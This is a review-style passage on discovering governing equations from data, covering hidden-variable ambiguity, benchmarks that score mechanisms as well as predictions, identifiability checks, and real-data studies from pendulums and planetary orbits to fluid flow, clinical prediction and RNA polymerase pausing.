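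| Stepaniants and colleagues | Recovery variable of a nerve cell | Two variables, cubic polynomials | Equivalent equations at up to 50% noise |
| Stepaniants and colleagues | Lorenz $z$ | Three variables, polynomials | Correct equations, apart from the scale of $z$ |
| Stepaniants and colleagues | Lorenz $y$ and $z$ | Three variables, polynomials | Close, but not equivalent |
| Bakarji and colleagues | Lorenz $y$ and $z$ | Three variables, polynomials | Six terms, not equivalent |

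I left out the partial-data results of *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*, which reports exact recovery of 61.2% of systems with half their variables hidden.

The figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not define exact recovery for a system with missing variables. The paper also allows hidden variables to follow only $\dot{z} = az + b$, so they can't respond to the measured ones. The lynxes, whose births depend on the hares, could not be a hidden variable. The breakdown by field is inconsistent because the paper calls a gain of 22.8 points the largest and one of 23.1 the smallest.

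Several results in the table are not the equations that generated the data. As with the square of the lynx count, a different hidden variable can leave the measured record unchanged. Suppose a search on the hare counts returns

$$\dot{x} = x + 0.075x^2 - 0.1xh, \qquad \dot{h} = 1.875x - 1.5h.$$

These equations give exactly the same hare numbers as the true ones, because $h$ is $y + 0.75x$, the lynxes plus three quarters of the hares. But they suggest a different mechanism, in which hares breed faster when there are more of them and the hidden population grows in proportion to the hares, whether or not the two meet.

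The two versions forecast the hares equally well, but they differ when someone acts on the hidden variable. With 30 hares and 5 lynxes, shooting half the lynxes raises the hares' growth from 15 a month to 22.5. A warden who took $h$ for the number of lynxes would halve it from 27.5 to 13.75 and predict growth of 56 a month. To get the right answer from the equations, the warden would need to know how to convert lynxes into $h$, which can't be worked out from the hare counts.

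Stepaniants and colleagues use a test that allows for this ambiguity. They eliminate the hidden variables from both the recovered model and the true one, then compare the remaining equations for the measured variable. The hare model above and their nerve-cell model pass, while their Lorenz model from $x$ alone fails by a small margin. This seems the fairest standard for a record with missing variables, since it tests exactly what the data can determine, but it can be used only when the true equations are known.

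Choosing the shortest equations doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In the nerve-cell model, measuring $w$ from a different zero point removes the constant $I$, leaving six terms instead of seven and exactly the same voltage. A search that favors short equations would select the six-term version even with perfect data. Bakarji and colleagues say it is unknown whether any training objective could recover the original equations exactly from one variable and a random start. Fitting $x$ alone can't recover them exactly, because it leaves the scale of the hidden variables undetermined. Whether training can reliably find the original form up to scale remains an open question.

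Checking candidates for identifiability, as Yuan and Benyahia do for a sulfide oxidation reaction in *Comprehensive Framework for Model Discovery and Discrimination*, helps with part of this. But the checks examine the constants and hidden variables of one model at a time, so two models can both pass and still fit the same record, as two versions of the hare equations would once someone fixed the scale of the hidden population. Measuring another quantity helps more. Stepaniants and colleagues had narrowly missed Lorenz's own equations, and adding $y$ to the record was enough to recover them. Similarly, a few counts of lynxes would show that $h$ is not the number of lynxes.

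## Tests that score the mechanism as well as the formula

Two sets of equations can give exactly the same hare record but imply different hare death rates. With 20 hares and 5 lynxes, the predator-prey equations used so far give 20 hares born and 10 killed each month. The rival equations from the withheld-variable experiments, which replace the lynxes with $h = y + 0.75x$, give 50 born and 40 killed. Both give a net growth of 10 hares a month, so scoring the hare record alone can't distinguish them.

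Kepler's law and Newton's gravity are a milder case of the same problem, since Kepler's law gives the correct periods without including a force. Philosophers often call such laws phenomenological, though Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish several uses of the word and argue that some of the laws it covers do explain. Several benchmarks from 2026 score the law and the mechanism separately.

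### Reactions in biological systems

SysBio-SR, from Rao and colleagues, contains 198 published models of processes such as metabolism, signalling and cell division. A method receives 512 noiseless readings of every variable from a single run and returns equations. The trajectory score is the $R^2$ of those equations when simulated from a new starting point.

The reaction score covers 161 of the systems. If $P$ is the share of the proposed reactions that are right and $R$ the share of the true reactions that the method found, the score is

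$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A reaction counts as right if it has the right substances and the right type of rate law, whatever its constants. The benchmark has three main types of rate law. In mass action, the rate is proportional to a product of amounts, as in the term $0.1xy$. A Michaelis–Menten rate levels off as the amount grows, just as a lynx's kill rate levels off when the lynx gets full. A Hill rate, $x^n/(K^n + x^n)$, can act as a switch that turns on near $x = K$.

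Rao and colleagues ran 11 methods, but only three return reactions that they could score. KineSelect is their own.

| Method | Trajectory $R^2$ | All reactions, $F_1$ | Mass action | Michaelis–Menten | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive SINDy | 0.142 | 0.292 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| SISR | 0.426 | 0.391 | 0.395 | 0 | 0 |
| KineSelect | 0.508 | 0.447 | 0.503 | 0.059 | 0.025 |

The zeros for Reactive SINDy and SISR occur because their candidate terms include no fractions. KineSelect can express all three types, but it found only 10 of the 47 true Michaelis–Menten terms and 5 of the 163 Hill terms. The 10 were among nearly 300 Michaelis–Menten terms that it proposed.

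A good trajectory score often hid wrong reactions. KineSelect reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 on 65 of the 161 systems, and in 18 of those its reaction score was below 0.5. For SISR the figure was 17 of 56, and for Reactive SINDy 7 of 16. One of the examples is a cell-cycle model with a single variable:

$$\dot{x} = k_1 - \frac{k_2x^9}{K^8 + x^8}.$$

The substance forms at a constant rate, and its removal switches on once $x$ passes $K$. KineSelect returned a constant, a term in $x$ and a term in $x^2$. This equation has an $R^2$ of 0.993 from the new starting point, but a biologist could not learn from it that there is a switch. One of its three terms is correct, and the true equation has two terms, so it scores 0.4.

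Equations can also match more of the true mechanism and still fail to reproduce the system's behavior. On a model of daily biological rhythms, KineSelect matched more of the true reactions than SISR did (0.588 against 0.375), but neither set of equations reproduced the oscillations.

The two goals can conflict when a program chooses from a fixed list of candidates, because the model that forecasts best may have more wrong reactions. From KineSelect's candidates, Rao and colleagues picked the smallest model whose error was within a set multiple of the lowest error. Raising the multiple from 1.05 to 20 increased the reaction score from 0.323 to 0.417 but lowered the trajectory $R^2$ from 0.598 to 0.527.

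Rao and colleagues acknowledge that one run may cover too few states to distinguish competing mechanisms, so some of the missed reactions may have been impossible to find. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes SciGym, which also scores both reactions and trajectories but lets an agent choose its own experiments within a fixed budget.

### Laws with the internal variables removed

MechBench, which Zihan Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University published in 2026, does more to ensure that every problem can be solved. According to the outlet 机器之心, the team started from 16 families of mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. They altered each mechanism in up to five ways, so that an agent could not answer with the textbook version, and then eliminated the internal variables, as with the lynxes in the hares' equation. The agent sees data on the remaining variables and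 some scientific background, and must return both the law connecting those variables and the mechanism behind it. The benchmark has 512 problems, 80 of which form a core set.

Mechanisms are hard to compare as text, so the team uses a probe, a quantity that the mechanism determines but the law does not. For the hares, a probe could be the number killed per month. The hare equation gives only the net growth of 10, while a proposed mechanism has to give a number of deaths, and a mechanism that gives 10 deaths is different from one that gives 40.

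This only works if the quantity can't be calculated from the variables in the law. One of the team's examples is a planet's acceleration towards the sun. Kepler's law doesn't contain it, but anyone who assumes steady motion in a circle can calculate it as $4\pi^2a/T^2$ without knowing about gravity. The force on the planet would be a harder test, since calculating it also requires the planet's mass.

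The team also discarded any problem for which they found an equally plausible rival mechanism that produces the same observations. The hares would probably fail this screen if the agent had only the hare record, because it would have no way to tell 10 deaths from 40. The problem would pass if the background stated that each hare breeds at a constant rate, since that rules out the rival.

These are the core set results for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with two models. The counts come from the reported percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number of the 80 problems.

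| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Law recovered | 28 (35%) | 58 (72.5%) |
| Mechanism recovered | 11 (13.75%) | 38 (47.5%) |
| Law recovered but mechanism missed | 18 | 25 |
| Mechanism recovered when given the correct law | 36 (45%) | not reported |

GPT-6 Astra found twice as many laws as GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times as many mechanisms. The gap between laws and mechanisms found is about the same for both models in percentage points, but when GPT-6 Astra finds the correct law, it also finds the correct mechanism 57% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Problems with all five alterations remain much harder. On those, GPT-6 Astra recovered half of the laws and 12.5% of the mechanisms.

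In the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol was given the correct law. Its mechanism count rose from 11 to 36, so a good part of its difficulty was finding the law. It still failed on 44 problems, which is the best evidence here that explaining a law is a separate skill from finding it. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because a search for rival mechanisms can miss one, and failing a problem with an undiscovered rival would look like a failure of reasoning.

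### Altered versions of familiar laws

In MechBench, the alterations guard against recitation. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) uses them to test whether an agent follows data that contradict what it learned in training. Each simulated world with a textbook law has a twin whose law is slightly different. In the gravity twin, for instance, the force weakens as $r^{-2.3}$ instead of $r^{-2}$. An agent running on Claude Code received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to report the law.

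Chauhan scored each law twice. It passed on prediction if its error stayed under 10% both on a continuation of the record and from new starting conditions. It passed on mechanism if its form matched the true one, whether or not the predictions were good. These are the results in the altered worlds:

| Altered law | Predicted well | Mechanism recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Drag proportional to speed to the power 1.6, not 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
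| Gravity falling as $r^{-2.3}$, not $r^{-2}$ | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring force proportional to displacement to the power 1.3, not 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum with an extra term for large swings | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| All 20 runs, including two other families | 8 | 5 |

A moving object slows down under either drag law, so the two paths are similar. In one run, the agent's own analysis put the exponent at about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it reported linear drag because that was simpler. The errors were 2.3% and 8.4%, so it passed the prediction test. A preference for short formulas usually helps a search, but here it led the agent to disregard its own evidence.

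With gravity, a wrong exponent can be easy to detect even when the orbit is hard to predict. Under the usual inverse-square law, the point where a planet comes closest to its star stays in the same place. With an exponent of 2.3, that point moves by about 70° on each orbit if the orbit is nearly circular, and one agent used this shift to reject the usual exponent. But if the estimated strength of the force is off by 1%, the period is off by 0.5%, and after ten orbits the predicted planet is 18° away from the real one. Chauhan offers this kind of accumulated error as a plausible explanation after the fact. The study's plan also included extra diagnostics for systems where such errors build up, though they do not change which runs passed.

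The experiment doesn't yet show whether familiarity with the textbook law caused the failures in the altered worlds. Only 22 of the 60 planned runs had produced a result, and just two of those were in worlds with the textbook law. Both succeeded, but two runs are too few for a reliable comparison. Chauhan had also not finished checking whether the data in each altered world could distinguish it from the familiar one, and had not run a program such as PySR, which has no textbook knowledge to overcome.

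*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) reports a coding agent's attempts to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in simulated detector data. In 4 of 20 attempts, and in 4 of 8 with two other models, the result looked right but rested on reasoning that failed when conditions changed.

### Accuracy and insight on open problems

All of these tests have a known answer. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 26 research problems that specialists have only partly solved, such as how the ice in Antarctic ice shelves flows. The problems were assembled with ten scientists. An agent runs experiments on a simulator for up to four hours, then submits an explanation and a program that makes predictions. Few of the answers would be a single short equation, so the task is broader than symbolic regression.

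The team scored the predictions on held-out data. To score insight, they wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about whether a mechanism accounts for some finding, such as why ice deforms differently when stretched than when compressed. Two language models judged whether each finding followed from the submitted mechanism and also checked for violations of basic assumptions in the field.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a violation |
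|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents surpass human scientists in accuracy, but in their main results the best two agents score just below the scientists. The human lead in insight is probably somewhat inflated, because many of the questions came from the scientists' own earlier findings, and the scientists had far more than four hours. This doesn't affect the comparison between agents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have the same accuracy but differ by 13 points on insight, so scoring prediction alone would have ranked them equal.

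### Failures that no reasoner could avoid

A low mechanism score can mean that the agent reasoned badly or that its data were not enough to identify the mechanism. Some failures were clearly avoidable. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain datasets in words. A separate language model then read only the explanation and predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. On the hard tasks, the best agent's explanations led to correct predictions 51% of the time. A correct description in words scored 83%, and one with equations and constants scored 97.5%.

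On 40 of the tasks, the researchers also gave two agents a summary of how the outcome varied with the conditions. The agents could have calculated everything in it from their own data, but it raised both scores by 10 points, so at least that part of the shortfall came from overlooking evidence. The cause of the rest is harder to determine because, as the researchers acknowledge, the observations may support several explanations.

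*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) presents a program built to tell the two kinds of failure apart while an agent is still working. The program calculates how much each prediction of the agent's current model would change if each constant changed slightly. If some combined change in the constants leaves every prediction the same, the data can't determine them. The program then checks whether any other experiment of the same kind could. It returns one of three verdicts: keep searching, run a better experiment of the same kind, or switch to a different kind.

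They applied this to ODEBench, a collection of 63 differential equations that researchers use to test equation discovery. In 60 of the 62 systems with free constants, the planned data were enough. A model of harvesting needed one more starting point. The last was a capacitor charging through a resistor,

$$\dot{q} = \frac{V - q/C}{R},$$

where $q$ is the charge, $V$ the voltage, $C$ the capacitance and $R$ the resistance. Doubling $V$ and $R$ and halving $C$ leaves the equation unchanged, so no record of the charge can determine all three, however many starting points it includes.

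Their analysis of another benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, which had not been checked this way, found two simulated worlds where the top mark for explanation required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. In those worlds, all 15 entries that predicted the motion accurately failed on explanation. In worlds where the distinction was possible, 5 of 9 such entries failed. Without the check, all 15 failures would have looked like evidence that the agents could predict the motion but not understand it.

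Shetty and Braga-Neto also built a test, the Alien Universe, in which they can switch identifiability on and off while the law stays the same. Two bodies attract or repel each other with a force proportional to an amplitude times the product of their hidden charges. An agent that sees only one pair can't separate the amplitude from the charges, because an amplitude of 1 with a product of 6 gives the same motion as an amplitude of 2 with a product of 3. The star's mass is hidden inside $\theta$ in the same way when all the planets belong to one star. An agent that sees a family of pairs with different charges can find that the strength of the force depends on a property of the bodies. Even then, doubling every charge and quartering the amplitude leaves the forces unchanged, so someone has to supply one charge to fix the scale.

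All eight runs with the family reached at least the third level on the researchers' scale of discovery, compared with one of eight without it. The researchers acknowledge that two other things could have contributed to the difference. The instructions for the family version also told the agent that each body has a property of its own, which is a large part of what it was supposed to discover. The runs also shared a memory of lessons from earlier proposals, so they were not independent. Shetty and Braga-Neto therefore present the comparison as a check that the switch works, not as a measure of the agent's ability.

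Their program tests only the constants of the model the agent has proposed, so a wrong model will pass if the data determine its constants. The verdict "keep searching" therefore means that the data can fix this model's constants, but a different mechanism might fit the same data equally well. MechBench's search for rivals addresses this problem. A benchmark would need both checks to show that a missed mechanism could have been found from the data. SysBio-SR has neither so far, and Chauhan's check was unfinished.

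When rival mechanisms still fit the data, the position paper *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models* (2026) recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. For the hare record, that would mean reporting two possible death rates, 10 and 40 deaths a month in a population of 20, and explaining that counting dead hares would show which is right.

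## Equations found in real measurements

Researchers have to check a formula found in real measurements against something outside the search, such as a known physical law, a separate measurement of a hidden quantity, or a new experiment.

### Energy laws from filmed pendulums

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, looked for conserved quantities, like $G$ on a predator-prey cycle, in recordings of four devices from undergraduate physics. The devices were a mass between springs on an air track, two masses joined by springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. The researchers measured positions with motion-tracking software and calculated velocities and accelerations from them.

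Many formulas stay constant for reasons that have nothing to do with the device. For any angle $\theta$, $\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta$ equals 1, and $4.56 + 1/(100 + \theta^2)$ hardly changes. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a candidate to predict how one variable changes relative to another. If $f(\theta, \omega)$ stays constant for a pendulum with angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, then over a short time

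$$\frac{\Delta\theta}{\Delta\omega} \approx -\frac{\partial f/\partial\omega}{\partial f/\partial\theta}.$$

The recording gives the measured ratio of the change in angle $\theta$ to the change in angular velocity $\omega$, and the candidate formula gives a predicted ratio to compare with it. For a pendulum one metre long, the energy is proportional to $\omega^2 - 19.6\cos\theta$, which correctly predicts a ratio of $-\omega/(9.8\sin\theta)$. The formula $4.56 + 1/(100 + \theta^2)$ does not contain $\omega$, so it predicts a ratio of zero, as if the angle never changed. For $\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta$, the predicted ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no prediction.

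For each device the program returned about ten formulas of different sizes, and the researchers chose one by inspection. For the double pendulum they chose

$$k_1\omega_1^2 + k_2\omega_2^2 + k_3\,\omega_1\omega_2\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2) - k_4\cos\theta_1 - k_5\cos\theta_2,$$

which has the form of the energy. The search took 30 to 40 hours, or 7 to 8 when it started with terms from the simpler devices' formulas. The constants $k_1$ to $k_5$ absorb the masses and lengths of the two arms. To work out how, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with known masses and lengths, refitted the constants to each, and searched for formulas for the constants. One result was $k_4/k_1 = 19.6/L_1$, where $L_1$ is the length of the upper arm and 19.6 is twice the acceleration due to gravity.

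The law the program found depended on which motions had been recorded. From fast, chaotic swings alone, it returned conservation of angular momentum, which is a shorter formula than the exact energy law and roughly right when gravity matters little. From slow swings alone, it returned approximations that hold only for small angles. Combining the two recordings produced the exact energy law. Someone who didn't already know that law would have had less reason to add the slow swings.

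### Did physics enter through the criterion?

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program worked "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012) disputes this and identifies an error in the published criterion.

The error concerns systems with more than two variables. There the supplement to the 2009 paper treats two variables, $x$ and $y$, as dependent on each other and takes the dependence from the data. If $r$ is the recorded ratio $\Delta x/\Delta y$, the candidate's prediction becomes

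$$\frac{\partial f/\partial y + r\,\partial f/\partial x}{\partial f/\partial x + (1/r)\,\partial f/\partial y} = r,$$

whatever $f$ is. Every candidate, however absurd, would get a perfect score. The supplement works through the double pendulum's energy and arrives at this same cancellation, which Schmidt and Lipson took as a sign that the energy passes the test.

Hillar and Sommer are right about the printed formula. A search that used it would have returned arbitrary expressions, so the program presumably used something else. Hillar and Sommer suggest that it used ordinary partial derivatives, as in the pendulum example above, with either a plus or a minus sign in front of the ratio. The supplement does mention changing the sign.

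They argue that this version has physics built into it. With the minus sign, the criterion follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics, and the search finds the energy. With the plus sign, it amounts to Newton's second law for certain forces, and the search finds the Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For the one-metre pendulum, the Lagrangian is proportional to $\omega^2 + 19.6\cos\theta$, which is not conserved.

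How much this objection matters depends on the device. For a single pendulum, the criterion with the minus sign only requires $f$ to stay constant, which involves calculus but no physics. For two masses on springs, applying the criterion to one mass's position and velocity at a time requires more than conservation, and the energy satisfies it because each mass obeys Newton's second law. The objection is strongest for the Lagrangians, since a search for constant quantities would never return one.

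Hillar and Sommer circulated a first version of their comment, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and a bibliography of genetic programming lists a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected the comment. Physical knowledge also entered through the choice of input variables, which partly determined the kind of law the program found. Schmidt and Lipson report that, given only positions, the program found that the pendulum moves on a circle. Given velocities as well, it found energy laws, and given accelerations, it found equations of motion.

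### The masses of planets and moons

In the pendulum study, the hidden constants remained combined in the $k$s. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) recovered hidden constants together with the law. The study used the positions of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour from 1980 to 2013, and left out all the masses. It used the first 30 years for training and the last three for checking.

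They trained a graph network, as Cranmer's team had done with simulated particles, and then ran PySR on its force function. They added one adjustable number $m_i$ for each body. The network calculates a force for each of the 465 pairs, adds up the forces on each body, and divides the sum by that body's $m_i$ to get an acceleration. Training adjusts the network's weights and the 31 values of $m_i$ together until the accelerations match the data.

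Dividing by $m_i$ builds in Newton's second law, but it doesn't by itself make $m_i$ a mass. The network could multiply every force on a body by any number and let the division cancel it. Newton's third law, which Lemos and colleagues also built in, prevents this. Body $j$ accelerates body $i$ by $GM_j/r^2$, where $M_j$ is its true mass, so the network has to assign the pair a force of $m_iGM_j/r^2$. Seen from the other body, the force has to be $m_jGM_i/r^2$. The third law makes the two equal, so

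$$\frac{m_i}{M_i} = \frac{m_j}{M_j},$$

and the learned numbers are proportional to the true masses. Setting the sun's number to 1 fixes the proportion.

From 500 examples of the network's forces, PySR tested over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best score was Newton's:

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}.$$

At that stage the masses were off by 9.1% on average. The team then replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, which cut the average error to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, but with the formula and the refitted masses, the predictions over the three test years were as good as those of Newton's law with the correct masses.

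The errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on something else. The Earth's mass is easy to find because the Earth has a moon. The Moon's distance from the Earth is 0.00257 times the Earth's distance from the sun, and its period is 0.0748 years, so Newton's version of Kepler's third law gives the Earth a mass of $0.00257^3/0.0748^2$, or about three millionths of the sun's mass. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid hardly affect the motion of other bodies.

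The hidden masses could be inferred because the record identifies each body, the masses never change, and most of the bodies visibly pull on others. A table of planets from many stars that omits the masses and the stars' names lacks this structure.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they needed Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that space has no preferred direction, and that their choice of coordinates and logarithms helped. The positions they describe as observations come from Horizons, a NASA service that calculates them from a gravitational model fitted to observations. The data therefore already reflected a model of gravity, and they were much cleaner than telescope measurements.

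### A fluid with unmeasured pressure and driving force

In *Robust learning from noisy, incomplete, high-dimensional experimental data*, Reinbold, Kageorge and colleagues (2021) studied a real flow in a shallow tray, about 18 by 23 centimetres, that held a thin layer of salty water on top of a lubricating liquid. Magnets under the tray and an electric current through the water drove the flow. Cameras followed tiny fluorescent beads to measure the horizontal velocity $\mathbf{u}$ across the tray. The search had no data on the pressure $p$ or the driving force $\mathbf{f}$, both of which vary from place to place.

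The researchers first used symmetry to shorten the candidate library. Because the layer is the same everywhere and in every direction, each term has to be a vector built from the velocity without favouring any direction, and its coefficient has to be constant. They kept only the simplest such terms and dropped those that are zero because the fluid hardly compresses. This left five terms with unknown coefficients, plus pressure and force.

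To remove the pressure and the force, they used the weak form of the equation over blocks of space and time. They chose its smooth weight functions so that both unmeasured terms integrate to zero:

- The driving force doesn't change with time. They chose weights whose values in the second half of each block are the negatives of those in the first half, so a steady push contributes equal and opposite amounts.
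- Pressure pushes fluid from high to low, as a slope pushes a ball downhill. On a walk that ends where it started, the climbs and descents cancel. They chose weights that form closed swirls, so the contributions of the pressure cancel in the same way.

This works because both hidden terms are added to the rest of the equation and the researchers knew one useful fact about each. The same method would not remove the lynxes from the hares' equation, where the number of lynxes multiplies the number of hares and changes in an unknown way.

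Fifty blocks with four weight functions each gave 200 equations for the five coefficients. The program then deleted terms whose contribution was small, not terms whose coefficient was small, which avoids the trouble with units that affects the simplest form of SINDy. Over 30 random placements of the blocks, the same three terms consistently survived:

$$\frac{\partial\mathbf{u}}{\partial t} = \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} - \kappa\mathbf{u} - \lambda(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} + \frac{\mathbf{f} - \nabla p}{\rho}.$$

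The $\nu$ term describes friction within the layer, the $\kappa$ term describes drag from below, and the $\lambda$ term describes the flow carrying its own momentum. The constant $\rho$ only sets the units of pressure and force.

Physicists had already derived an equation of this form from theory, but the coefficients were new. The drag coefficient $\kappa$ was about 25% higher than the theoretical value. An earlier study had found that the real flow becomes unstable at a different driving strength than theory predicts, and had estimated that 22% more drag would explain the difference. The two estimates came from different evidence, so their agreement makes it more likely that the theory's drag term is too small.

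The equation also let the team recover the hidden quantities. Once the three coefficients are known, the part of the measured acceleration they don't explain must come from pressure and force, which a standard decomposition separates. The team compared the recovered force with one calculated from direct measurements of the magnetic field, which they had not used in the search. The two maps were almost indistinguishable. Since the team scaled both to the same maximum, this confirms the pattern of the force but not its strength. This is still a better check than was possible for the colour-changing chemical reaction in the withheld-variable experiments, where nobody had measured the hidden variable.

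The method breaks down when the flow is steady, because weights that cancel a steady force then cancel every other term too, and the equation reduces to zero equals zero. At the weakest driving Reinbold and colleagues tried, the flow oscillated only slightly, and their estimates of $\nu$ and $\kappa$ varied much more from one recording to the next. They suggest recording the flow while it is still settling. They also point out that no general method exists for working out which unmeasured quantities an equation needs. They knew from fluid dynamics that theirs needed pressure and force.

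### Formulas that flag patients

In medicine, the aim may be a short rule that a doctor can check, even if it doesn't reflect a scientific law. In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) wanted to find patients whom doctors should test for primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormonal cause of high blood pressure that often goes undiagnosed. Guidelines recommend the test for people with apparent treatment-resistant hypertension, which roughly means blood pressure that stays high on three drugs or needs at least four to control.

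The researchers used health records for about 1,200 patients and reviewed the charts to determine who had the condition. Their program, FEAT, uses genetic programming to build a few features from the records and combines them into a weighted score. They kept 300 patients for testing. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. AUPRC summarises the share of flagged patients who have the condition as the threshold for flagging changes. A perfect model scores 1 on both.

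| Model | Size | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 67 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Logistic regression, few inputs | 130 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 331 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| FEAT | 11 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 119,760 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

FEAT matched the best of the potentially readable models at a small fraction of their size. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was clearly more accurate than FEAT. On 25 other prediction tasks using intensive-care records, FEAT's ten-feature models had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for logistic regression of the same size and 0.77 for a neural network about ten thousand times as large.

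A doctor can read the whole FEAT model for resistant hypertension. These factors raise or lower a patient's score:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three or more blood-pressure drugs | +1.33 |
| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 | +0.95 |
| Variation in yearly visits while on two drugs | −0.52 |
| Typically at least 1.25 visits a year while on four or more drugs | +0.49 |
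| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | +0.42 |
| Highest calcium reading above 10.1 mg/dL | +0.40 |

Most of this restates the definition of the condition. Experts had prepared inputs for the program, such as the number of visits while on three drugs. The calcium rule surprised the researchers, who could investigate it because they could see it. Patients with resistant hypertension more often had a high calcium reading, and high readings were associated with longer use of thiazide diuretics, common blood-pressure drugs that can raise calcium. An overactive parathyroid gland, which raises calcium and often accompanies high blood pressure, may explain a few other cases.

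Calcium is therefore probably a stand-in for treatment. It is useful for finding patients with resistant hypertension, but lowering their calcium would probably not cure it, and the rule could stop working if doctors switched to other drugs.

At the threshold the researchers chose, they estimated that 70% of flagged patients would have resistant hypertension, and the model caught 62% of patients with the condition. They expect about one flagged patient in seven to have the hormonal disorder. The model wrongly flagged some people with heart failure or kidney disease, and a larger logistic regression handled these patients better. The score still worked in clinics whose patients weren't in the training data, but these clinics all belonged to one health system. The study didn't test whether doctors make better decisions when they see the formula, and the apartment-pricing experiments suggest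 that they may not.

### An equation that led to a laboratory experiment

Only a new experiment can test a formula on something nobody knew beforehand. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) report one in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*. They studied RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies most human genes into RNA and often pauses as it moves along the DNA.

The program prompts a language model for candidate terms and fits a weighted sum of them. It then sets each weight to zero in turn and records how much the error rises on data kept out of the fit. It keeps the six terms whose removal raises the error most, then prompts the language model with those terms to get more. The program repeats this along many branches of a search tree.

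The team used the program to predict the strength of each pause from data that included a map of DNA methylation, the small chemical tags that cells attach to DNA. In the resulting equation, methylation had a negative effect overall, which suggested that methylation inside genes suppresses pausing. Biologists had debated its role there. The team then treated human colon-cancer cells with 5-azacytidine, a drug that depletes methylation, and mapped the pauses again. In both repeats of the experiment, pauses were more frequent and stronger than in untreated cells.

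The experiment supports the direction of one effect but doesn't test the rest of the equation. A prediction of direction alone has an even chance of being right by luck. The reported p-values are below $10^{-32}$, but they come from comparing about 3,000 pause sites per condition, with only two biological repeats. The drug also gets built into RNA, so it could affect the enzyme in ways unrelated to methylation. The paper uses the word "supported" for the hypothesis, while the conference slides by Saveliev and colleagues use "confirmed".

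Saveliev and colleagues call the equation an "interpretable approximation" that suggests hypotheses, not an exact mechanism. The methylation effect appeared in 7 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 on a second set of measurements. On a related benchmark, predicting pausing from 263 features, their formulas had the lowest error of any readable model but about 50% more error than a transformer, so they leave out some of the predictive information in the data. In a simulated lung-cancer problem with known equations, 12 of 25 runs recovered almost the exact terms, and the other 13 replaced part of the tumour's growth law with similar-looking functions. The true equation for the real cells is unknown, so nobody can tell whether the equation found there has nearly the right terms or similar-looking substitutes.

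### What published cases leave out

The pendulum and planet studies rediscovered known equations, and knowing the answer can influence a study before the search begins. Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning*, used AI Feynman to recover the elliptical orbit of Mars from the Rudolphine tables, which Kepler published in 1627. In one experiment they transformed the angles first, and in another they limited the search to a narrower range of orbital equations. Both choices are reasonable, but they are easier to make when one knows that the orbit is an ellipse. Kepler had also calculated the tables using his own ellipses, so the data already contained the law.

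Researchers rediscovering a known law can also tell whether the search has found it. When a chaotic recording of the double pendulum gave the momentum law, Schmidt and Lipson could recognise it as an approximation and add more data. With an unknown system, researchers usually stop at a short formula that fits well.

Failures are also missing from the published record. A group whose search returns an unreadable formula, or one that the next experiment contradicts, has little to publish, so the published cases can't show how often the method works. Suppose twenty groups each took a worthless equation and tested the direction of one of its effects. About ten would see the direction they predicted by chance, and those ten would have the better papers. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to fix a list of datasets before searching and report every result.
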